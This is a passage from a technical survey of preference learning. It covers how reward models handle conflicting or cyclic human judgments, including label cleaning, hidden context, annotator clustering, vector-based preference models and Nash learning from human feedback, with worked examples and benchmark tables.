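|---|---|---|---|
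| Keep them (6–4 for C) | 0.134, 0, −0.134 | 57% | 75% |
| Reverse them (6–4 for A) | 0.417, 0, −0.417 | 70% | 98% |
| Delete them | 0.847, 0, −0.847 | 84% | Over 99.9% |

Deletion makes the learner more confident here than reversal does, although it sounds more cautious. Without any votes comparing A and C, the model adds the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C, and no votes limit the total. Deleting all 12 votes that contradict the Kemeny ranking would be even worse, because every remaining pair would be unanimous and no finite rewards would fit.

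Ordinary datasets with two answers per prompt have no cycles to repair, so developers look for labels that conflict with an outside reference, such as another reward model. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 of these cleaning methods on four datasets by training Llama3-8B on the cleaned data. Removing suspect labels usually worked better than reversing them. The most reliable method removed a pair when more than half of six public reward models contradicted its label. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained chatbot's answers.

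| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing a label assumes the annotator picked the wrong answer, but often neither answer was good. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many vague prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Cleaning can also do harm. Removing the HelpSteer2 labels that a single AI judge disputed lowered the score from 6.51 to 5.66. Because a reward model gave the final scores, some of the committee's success may reflect agreement among reward models rather than better answers.

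Reversing labels worked better in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a widely used set of reward models. The team gathered 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools, and language models labeled more of it, guided by similar examples that people had checked. The team then used reward models trained on the results to choose which of the remaining pairs to keep or recheck. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

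Skywork's result may differ from Yeh and Li's because the evidence for each reversal was different. Skywork's checks drew on labels that people had verified, while the benchmark's committee consisted only of reward models. Human checking also made the largest difference in Skywork's own tests. In an early round, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while people who also had guidelines and research tools added 3.2. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model.

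### When the smallest repair is wrong

The main objection to minimal repair is that the smallest change may not be the one that corrects real mistakes. If the 30 votes came from the three groups described earlier, none of the 12 votes that contradict the Kemeny ranking is a mistake. No ranking agrees with more than 40% of these people on all three pairs, so a repair that removed people rather than individual votes would have to remove most of them.

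The harm adds up when the same people are always outvoted, because siding with the majority on every prompt removes their preferences from the data entirely. The cleaned dataset would look more consistent and be easier for a reward model to predict. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many sound labels a cleaning method removes, because nobody knows which labels are correct.

Defenders of repair can reply that confidence weights and human review limit the harm. Liu and colleagues concede that their filter may delete valid preferences, and they suggest weighting comparisons by the judge's certainty and using several judges. Such weights can change the result. If each of the six votes for C over A counted a third more than the other votes, the Kemeny ranking would lose its lead and three rankings would tie. But the weights help a minority only if its members are surer than everyone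 else.

Human review works best in the setting Mousseau and colleagues had in mind, where one person made all the judgments and can withdraw any of them. When the judgments come from a crowd, the reviewer is overruling other people. If the dataset records who cast each vote, the reviewer can at least check whose votes were deleted. Careless mistakes should be scattered across annotators and topics, so if most deletions fall on the same few people and the same kind of answer, the repair is probably removing a point of view.

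## Treating a contradiction as missing context

A learner can keep all of the conflicting judgments if each was right in its own context, whereas a minimal repair assumes that some must be discarded. For example, "C is better than A" and "A is better than C" are compatible if the first means that C is better for someone who wants a conversation and the second means that A is better for someone who wants a quick decision. The learner can represent this by adding the judge, the purpose or the situation to the reward function's input, so that the same answer can have different rewards in different contexts.

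### One reward function for each group

The votes on the three answers could come from three groups of annotators, each with a consistent ranking. Giving each group its own rewards removes the cycle.

| Group | Share | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a quick decision | 40% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants to read up first | 30% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Wants a conversation | 30% | 1 | 0 | 2 |

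A chatbot that knows a user's group can give every user their first choice, while one that always gives A does so for only 40% of users. The votes determine each group's ranking but not how strongly it prefers one option to another, so the values 2, 1 and 0 are only a convention.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the learner's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following or the day of the week. Random slips also count, so a noise model is the special case in which the context changes by chance at every vote. In the paper's model, reward depends on both the option and the context, and the chance that people prefer A to B is the share of contexts in which A has the higher reward, with ties counted as half.

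### Why Bradley–Terry ranks by Borda count

A learner that never sees the context must still give each option a single reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by Borda count, which in this case means by how often each option wins. As noted earlier, the best fit predicts each option's actual number of wins. Predicted wins rise with reward, so an option with a higher reward must have won more often.

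In the three-answer example, A's Borda count is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, B's is (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.50 and C's is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45.

A Borda count reflects how high each person ranks an option but not how much the person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 points, but 80% of votes go against mentioning the grant, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

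The ranking can mislead even when every majority prefers the option with the higher average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Share of contexts | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

X has by far the highest average and beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y still ranks first because it beats Z 90% of the time. (The paper's own Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, because it also counts each option's tie with itself.)

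Hidden context does less harm when it affects all options alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it shifts each option's reward by an independent random amount from the same distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward under mild conditions. The learned ranking also preserves any preference that everyone shares, because the preferred option wins at least as often against every rival and so has a higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the theorem to study crowds with different tastes but a shared dislike of unsafe behavior.

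Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, A ranks first, although it is the last choice of the people who want to read up first. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, C's Borda count would rise to 0.60 and B's would fall to 0.35. C, their second choice, would then rank first.

The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimated how strongly political groups favored each possible answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%.

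The same paper shows how Borda counts can favor an option that no group values highly. Three equally large groups judge a long, a medium and a short summary. The first group gives them rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the second 0, 1 and 4, and the third 0, 1 and 0. If each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time and ranks first, although its average reward is the lowest.

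### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of rewards, like the later bell-curve model of Zhang and colleagues. In one version the range is also a bell curve, and the chance of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (center of A − center of B) / √(width of A² + width of B²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the other version the network outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced rewards. Unlike the uncertainty that comes from having little data, these ranges don't necessarily shrink as votes accumulate, because they represent real variation between contexts.

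The method also measures how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset:

r² = (variance of the options' average rewards) / (that variance + average variance within an option)

An r² of 1 means the options alone explain all the variation in reward. For the group rewards in the three-answer example, r² is 0.01, so context accounts for 99% of the variation.

Distributional preference learning can detect hidden context in this way, but it can't resolve the cycle in the three-answer example. Suppose the learner has the exact reward distribution for each answer, for instance that A is worth 2 to 40% of people, 1 to 30% and 0 to 30%. If it draws each answer's reward independently, it predicts that A beats B 53.5% of the time, B beats C 53.5% of the time and C beats A 43.5% of the time. These are almost the same as the ordinary Bradley–Terry predictions. The separate distributions don't record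 that the people who like A most also like C least.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They accept that separate ranges are enough to flag a risky answer, but argue that in a task with several steps, a learner that doesn't track groups can't tell whether the same people lose out at every step.

### Conflicting labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

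Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a known conflict using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets of labels takes only the conversation as input, so the standard used for each label is hidden context.

The data initially contained little conflict to detect, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behavior, and the network could infer from the prompt which standard to apply. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with the researchers who created the dataset.

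They then trained reward models on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' choice of the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
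|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score each answer at the level its reward exceeds 99% of the time, near the bottom of its range. A harmful answer to a jailbreak often has a wide range because it is good by one standard and bad by the other, so its cautious score is low.

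The improvement comes from this caution. When the new models used the average of each range, they gave the harmful answer the higher score more often than the standard model did. The drop from 25.1% to 13.4% is 22 of the 187 pairs. That is a substantial difference, but it comes from one small test of reward models, not of chatbots trained on them. Caution also works only when some answer is acceptable to everyone. In the three-answer example, each answer is the last choice of at least 30% of people, so all three have the same cautious score.

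The r² measure detected the conflict. For the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the ten-value version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single r² is hard to interpret because it depends on the version used, but a fall when two datasets are combined suggests that they conflict. Detecting which individual pairs divide people is harder. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, distributional preference learning did only slightly better than guessing.

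### Recorded features and stated criteria

The simplest way to supply context is to record it. In the original HH-RLHF data, the prompt happened to show which standard applied, and the conflict largely disappeared. A developer can supply such context deliberately by storing each annotator's instructions, expertise or purpose with the vote.

*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgments about who should receive humanitarian aid, learns several sets of reward weights. A component called a gate determines how much each set counts, based on recorded facts about the context. This is meant to avoid averaging many cultures' judgments into a rule that none of them holds. The validation used a simulated population with known preferences, so it doesn't show how well recorded facts predict real people's judgments.

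Another approach is to tell annotators which criterion to judge by. They can score helpfulness, safety and style separately, and the developer can combine the scores differently for different uses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, object that such ratings cost more than simple comparisons, and that developers must choose the criteria before collecting the data, when they may not know which ones matter. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) doesn't need the criteria to be fixed in advance. It receives a few example judgments that share a criterion and predicts from them how someone applying that criterion would judge a new pair.

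### Inferring groups from the votes

If nobody recorded the relevant context, a learner can try to infer it from each person's votes. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) calculate each item's wins minus losses in each user's votes, group users with similar results, and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group. In the three-answer example, if each person judges all three pairs, someone who wants a quick decision gives A, B and C net wins of 2, 0 and −2, while someone who wants a conversation gives them 0, −2 and 2.

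Chidambaram and colleagues instead let each annotator belong partly to several groups. They begin with several copies of a chatbot and alternate between two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, based on how well that group's copy predicts the annotator's votes.
2. Retrain each copy on all the votes, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the learner has found the three groups in the three-answer example, and people vote against their own ranking 10% of the time. A new annotator prefers A to B and C to A. Someone who wants a conversation would cast both votes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Someone from either of the other groups would have to vote against their own ranking once, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given the groups' sizes, there is a 79% chance that the annotator wants a conversation.

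Identifying groups with different preferences requires at least two votes from the same person, or a richer kind of vote. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one two-way vote per person can't identify the groups, however many people vote. If half the population has some reward function and the other half has its exact opposite, votes on every pair split evenly, just as if nobody had any preference. But if each person picks the best of three options, a theorem from economics shows that votes from enough people can identify the whole distribution of preferences, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features and the options vary enough. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* describes a related proof that two-way comparisons can't show how preferences are correlated, but rankings of three options can.

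To test this, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases describing a person. The table shows how accurately the best model for each personality predicted those users' choices.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
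| Inferred groups, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Inferred groups, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known groups, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering three options helped with the opposite personalities, but inferring groups from a single choice still worked far worse than knowing them. Another test used national opinion polls to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 questions. With inferred groups, average accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for one model trained on everyone, so the extra models barely improved prediction even with many answers per person.

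People may not fall into a few groups. A learner can instead describe each person by a user vector, a list of numbers that sets how much different features of an answer matter to them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one network can infer a new person's reward weights from a handful of their comparisons. Getting enough data about each person is difficult. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform may have millions of comparisons but few repeated ones from any single user, and that one user's votes may be weak evidence of another's preferences.

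### Keeping every reward that some group could hold

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues keep a varied set of reward functions instead of trying to assign votes to groups. Each function in the set is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other reward function agrees with all the same judgments and at least one more. They prove that if nobody makes mistakes, the best behavior for each group is Pareto-optimal, so a complete Pareto-optimal set serves every group even when nobody knows who belongs to which.

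To find such a set, they use a procedure called lexicase selection:

1. Start with a pool of random reward functions and put the judgments in random order.
2. Keep only the reward functions that agree with the first judgment, then only those that also agree with the next, and so on. Skip any judgment that none of the remaining functions satisfy.
3. Save a survivor, reshuffle the judgments and repeat until there is a full new pool.
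4. Add small random changes to the new pool and start again.

Each shuffle puts different judgments first, so a minority's judgments sometimes take priority. In a simulated grid world, half the annotators wanted a robot to reach its goal through the top door and half through the bottom door. The method learned both behaviors without knowing which annotator had made which judgment, while repeated training with a standard method learned only one.

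On the same jailbreak test, averaging the scores of all the reward functions in the set ranked the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time. Using the tenth-percentile score lowered this to 15.0%. The cautious ten-value model did slightly better, at 13.4%, but the method that uses a set of reward functions adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

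Every group's reward function is in the Pareto-optimal set, but the set can also contain reward functions that no group holds. In the three-answer example, people voted both ways on every pair, so all six rankings are Pareto-optimal. If the starting pool contains all six, about 26% of the selections go to the three rankings that none of the three groups holds. The method needs more judgments from a particular user to choose among the six rankings.

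### Context within one person

One person can also judge by different standards on different occasions. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) cites a study of people's choices in six areas of personal finance, such as insurance and retirement saving. A single attitude to risk could explain the choices of only about 30% of the people studied.

A contradiction can even arise at a single moment, if a person has several competing motives. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an agent with three internal rankings that decide by majority. It takes an option that beats all the others on at least two rankings, and chooses at random if there isn't one. If its rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, it will always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Asking it again would produce the same cycle, so it would look like someone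 with stable circular preferences.

orthonormal suggests using such agents to test value learners. For example, if all three internal rankings put X above Y, the learner should not bring about Y when it could have brought about X. Bradley–Terry passes this test if every pair comes up equally often. Any option that loses to Y on two of the rankings also loses to X on those two, so X wins more often than Y. But passing doesn't require the learner to discover the three motives, so this test can't show whether it has understood the agent.

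*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user with two ways of choosing. System 2, which is deliberate, determines whether the user starts a recommended item, and system 1, which is impulsive, determines how long they stay. For example, someone at work wants calm music, but a favorite singer is more distracting and keeps them listening longer. A platform that maximizes listening time will recommend the singer, even though calm music is better for the user.

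The user can change the recommendations only by refusing some of them. Suppose the singer holds the user's attention for 60 minutes on average and calm music for 20. If the user always accepts calm music, it gives the platform more listening time only when they accept the singer less than a third of the time. Each time they refuse the singer, they miss music they would have enjoyed. Shirali proves that refusing benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Others end up following the platform's goal. Letting users send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, reduces how far ahead they need to look.

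A value learner therefore needs to record which process produced each piece of evidence. The time spent listening favors the singer and the decision to start favors calm music, so treating both as the same kind of evidence creates a contradiction. But Shirali assumes that the deliberate process is fully rational and acts on the user's true interests. Behavior alone could not establish that, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

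### Testing whether the context is real

Adding context can explain any set of votes. In the three-answer example, a learner needs to invent only two groups, one that ranks the answers A, B, C and one that ranks them C, B, A. Every possible vote agrees with one of these rankings, so all thirty votes fit, even though nobody in the three-group explanation ranks the answers C, B, A. Liang cites a similar result about individuals, that a broad class of models with several selves per person can't be tested unless the number of selves is limited.

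Liang's remedy is to charge for each added preference by minimizing

number of preferences + λ × number of unexplained choices

A preference is then worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors. In Liang's example, diners choose from menus of up to ten main dishes. When frog legs are also on the menu, they take this as a sign of a skilled chef and order dishes that are harder to cook. Otherwise they order easier ones. They sometimes make mistakes. One preference explains 47% of the choices and two explain 93%, but a third adds only 3 percentage points. This sharp drop in the gain suggests two real preferences plus some noise. An analyst who insisted on a perfect fit would infer six preferences.

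Liang proves that this method finds the right number of preferences if there is enough data, λ is suitable, the preferences differ enough, and errors are rare. The proof covers ten preferences only if the error rate is below about 5%. If people err 20% of the time, it covers at most two. Many annotators change their answers too often for the proof to cover many preferences, so a long list of inferred groups deserves suspicion.

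Knowing who cast each vote makes the test much stricter. A group's ranking must then fit all of a person's votes, so the trick with opposite rankings no longer works. If ten people in the three-answer example each judge all three pairs, one ranking fits all the votes of four people, two rankings cover seven people, and three cover all ten.

The best evidence for added context is that it predicts judgments the learner has not seen. We can hide one of each person's three votes and predict it from the other two. If the three groups are real and nobody errs, those two votes always identify the group and therefore the hidden vote. Predicting the majority choice for each pair is right only 67% of the time. If the votes are independent noise, knowing a person's other votes doesn't help.

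Saravanan and colleagues use their distinction between noise, lasting disagreement and lack of preference to decide how the learner should handle each question. If many annotators have no preference, the learner should ask more or abstain. If few lack a preference but disagreement lasts when the same people vote again, it should personalize. Otherwise, it should treat the disagreement as noise. In their simulations, repeating the question and letting people abstain, up to 64 times each, was enough to choose reliably among these responses, but with the same margins, their formal guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated pairs of votes for a single question.

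### Context to remove

Some contexts predict votes well but should not affect the chatbot's behavior. Suppose annotators who compared A with C always saw C first, and being first adds 0.6 to an answer's log odds. The 6–4 vote for C has log odds of 0.405. Subtracting the 0.6 leaves −0.195, so about 55% of people would prefer A without the advantage of being first. If position had no effect on the other two pairs, the cycle would disappear.

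A learner that included the order of the answers as context would fit the votes, but it would be absurd to reward C more for users who happen to see it first. The learner should estimate the effect of order and then leave it out of the reward. Better still, the developer can show the answers in random order so that, on average, neither gains from its position.

Fatigue is less clear-cut. If an annotator starts to prefer short answers only after labeling 200 pairs, that preference is a side effect of the work, and the learner should remove it. But a tired user who asks for a short answer has a reason for the request, and the chatbot should follow it. The definition of hidden context covers both cases without distinguishing them, so someone has to decide whether the circumstance gives users a reason to want a different answer.

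### Weighing the groups

Finding the groups does not settle how the chatbot should respond when a user's group is unknown or when everyone must get the same answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* mentions questions of truth and safety, where a common standard may matter more than individual taste.

The paper recommends maximizing the average reward across people. The rewards in the three-answer table average 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, so the chatbot would always give A, which is the last choice of people who want to read up first.

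Chidambaram and colleagues prefer to minimize the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by not having a chatbot trained for it alone. If we ignore the penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behavior, the resulting chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. Every group then has a regret of 1, whereas always giving A leaves one group with a regret of 2. The 40% who want a quick decision get no extra weight for being the largest group. In the opinion-poll test, this approach reduced the worst-off country's regret to 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on everyone.

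*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues against another rule, maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its votes but can change which group looks worst off, so the votes can't determine the result. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a rule that scores each answer using only the groups' rewards for that answer must be a weighted sum to avoid this problem. Regret also avoids it, because it compares each answer with the group's best outcome, so the added 10 cancels.

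Both the average and the largest regret depend on how much each group cares. If C were worth 3 instead of 2 to people who want a conversation, C would have the highest average reward, although nobody's ranking would change. If people in each group vote by the Bradley–Terry formula, a learner can estimate how much the group cares from how often its members vote against their own ranking. This assumes that a reward difference of 1 means the same to everyone, and a group that votes more consistently may be paying more attention rather than caring more.

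Even with perfect estimates, someone must choose the weights. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* calls this a social and policy question, and notes that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight than an equal average would.

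## Learning preferences without a single reward function

Even with added context, each answer still has one reward per group or situation. A learner can instead predict each comparison directly from the two answers, without assigning rewards. It can then represent the full size of all three majorities in the three-answer example, because the answers no longer have to fit on one scale.

The simplest way to learn preferences without a single reward function is to give a language model both answers at once and train it to predict which one people will choose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. The prediction can change when the answers swap places, and the model has to process every pair. For ten answers, that means 45 pairs, whereas a reward model processes each of the ten answers only once.

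### Vectors instead of rewards

Their General Preference Model avoids both problems by giving each answer a vector, a list of numbers, in place of a reward. In the smallest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the predicted log odds are

score(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

In matrix notation this is aᵀJb, where J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). J is antisymmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns reverses every sign, so swapping the two answers flips the sign of the score. For longer vectors, the score is the sum of several such terms, one for each pair of numbers.

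Two numbers per answer are enough to reproduce the three-answer votes exactly:

| Answer | Vector |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.847) |
| C | (−1, −0.405) |

For C over A, the score is (−1 × 0) − (−0.405 × 1) = 0.405, the log odds of a 6–4 vote. If we draw the vectors as arrows from a common point, an answer beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. The answers in a cycle have arrows that go all the way around the point. Bradley–Terry is the special case where every vector has the form (r, 1), so the score for A over B is r(A) − r(B). Those arrows all point into the same half of the plane, so they can't form a cycle.

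Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can reproduce any set of log odds. Their construction gives each answer its own marker, followed by half its log odds against every other answer, so the vectors store the whole table of log odds. The proof shows that the model can represent any cycle, but not that a network can predict cycles among answers it has never seen.

### Adding a reward for the overall ranking

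Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with two numbers per answer, this model cannot represent an answer E that beats A, B and C. The arrows of A, B and C would all have to lie within half a turn of E's in the same direction. But because the three answers form a cycle, their arrows go all the way around, and at least one must fall outside that half-turn.

Longer vectors can solve this by using one pair of numbers for the cycle and another for E's lead. Huang and colleagues argue that for any fixed length, some cycles can't be represented alongside an answer like E. Their proof is less general, because it fixes the cycle's vectors in advance and repeats the same numbers in every pair. A single pair could produce the same log odds for the cycle, leaving the other pairs free to represent E's lead. The proof therefore shows that some arrangements of the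 vectors can't accommodate E, which is more a training problem than a limit on what the model can represent.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model uses a reward for the ranking and vectors for the rest:

score(A over B) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

An answer with a high enough reward now beats all the others, even if they form a cycle. This builds the earlier split between scores and a cyclic component into the network. In the three-answer example, rewards of 0.147, 0 and −0.147 give the ranking. Three arrows of length 0.90, spaced a third of a turn apart, add the remaining 0.700 for each pair.

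The split fully separates the ranking from the cyclic part only if the vectors average to zero, as these three do. In one trained network, where every vector had length 1, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic part therefore probably included some of the ranking, so its size would not be a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Tests on constructed cycles and ordinary benchmarks

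Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt whose ratings formed a cycle when the criterion changed from one pair to the next, and they used each pair's criterion to label which answer was preferred. The model predicted 100% of the labels, compared with 50.0–62.9% for Bradley–Terry. No reward function could exceed 66.7%, because it must get at least one of the three comparisons in each cycle wrong.

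The test pairs came from the same small datasets as the training pairs, so the result provides little evidence about new prompts. It also provides little evidence about people, because no annotator expressed these circular preferences. They exist only because the researchers switched criteria between pairs, and recording the criterion for each pair would remove the cycles.

Huang and colleagues built similar sets and added a fourth answer that beat the other three. The General Preference Model with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. The hybrid learned to recognize the best answer faster than the version with four numbers and reached a higher final accuracy.

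They also used RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model has to pick a good answer from four candidates. The table gives average accuracy for networks built on two language models.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, two numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, four numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
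| Hybrid, two numbers and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, four numbers and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid has a small lead over the best alternative, 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Removing one design detail of the hybrid at a time, such as the limit on the size of the reward, changed the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. The researchers emphasize the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, but with Llama that lead is 74.51% to 73.53%. This is apparently a difference of one question, since all the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102.

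The General Preference Model's advantage over Bradley–Terry has mostly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues reported a lead of 7.4 points with Gemma-2B on the older RewardBench, but on RewardBench 2 the lead is at most 0.5 points. Neither benchmark can show that representing cyclic preferences helps, because both test whether a model prefers good answers to bad ones, and a single ranking is enough for that.

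### Choosing a mix of answers

Without rewards, a chatbot has no highest-scoring answer to aim for. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues propose that it choose at random among several answers, in proportions that no other mix beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and the one people prefer wins. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that such a mix always exists, by a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the same solution, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

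To find the mix for the three-answer example, we require every answer to tie with it. Let p(A), p(B) and p(C) be the proportions. A beats B by 40 percentage points and loses to C by 20, so A ties with the mix when 0.4 × p(B) = 0.2 × p(C). B loses to A by 40 points and beats C by 40, so B ties when p(A) = p(C). The proportions must add up to 1, which gives

40% A, 20% B, 40% C.

For example, this mix wins 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 50% of the time against a chatbot that always gives A.

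C ranks last by Borda count, yet the chatbot gives it as often as it gives A. In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C's share is 40% because A beats B 7–3. If the chatbot gave A more often and C less often, a rival that always gave C would win more than half the comparisons against it.

A chatbot that always switched to whichever answer beat its current one would go from A to C to B and back to A. To prevent this cycling, Munos and colleagues train the chatbot against a blend of its current and original versions, and prove that this converges when the algorithm can adjust each answer's probability separately. They also keep the usual penalty for departing from the original behavior. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. At this equilibrium, each answer's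 probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(win rate against the mix / penalty weight). With equal original probabilities and a penalty weight of 0.1, the three-answer mix becomes 42.7% A, 26.7% B and 30.6% C.

A developer can also skip the training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proposes sampling several answers to a prompt, predicting the result of every comparison between them, and solving for the equilibrium mix of answers. The chatbot then draws its answer from that mix.

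### When majority cycles are likely

A mix of answers is needed only when no single answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues, who proved the no-cycle test for majority preferences, used a simulation to estimate how often this happens. When every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three answers was equally likely, about 6% of divisions produced a majority cycle.

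Cycles become more likely with more answers. If at least three annotators independently rank n answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and a person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of answers grows.

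This result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that reward functions can't fully capture human preferences. In the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the reward. If the weights differ and the whole population voted, the majority would prefer the answer with the higher weight in every pair, so there would be no cycle. Cycles become nearly certain only because the number of answers grows while the panel stays the same size, so that chance reverses some of the majorities. The theorem therefore shows a problem with small panels, and is little evidence about whether the population's preferences are circular.

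Even when there is a cycle, one answer may beat every other, as E does above. Voting theorists call such an answer a Condorcet winner. Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of having one shrinks as the number of answers, n, grows. The chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it, and roughly in proportion to 1/n with an even number of annotators.

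### What reward-based and Nash-based training return

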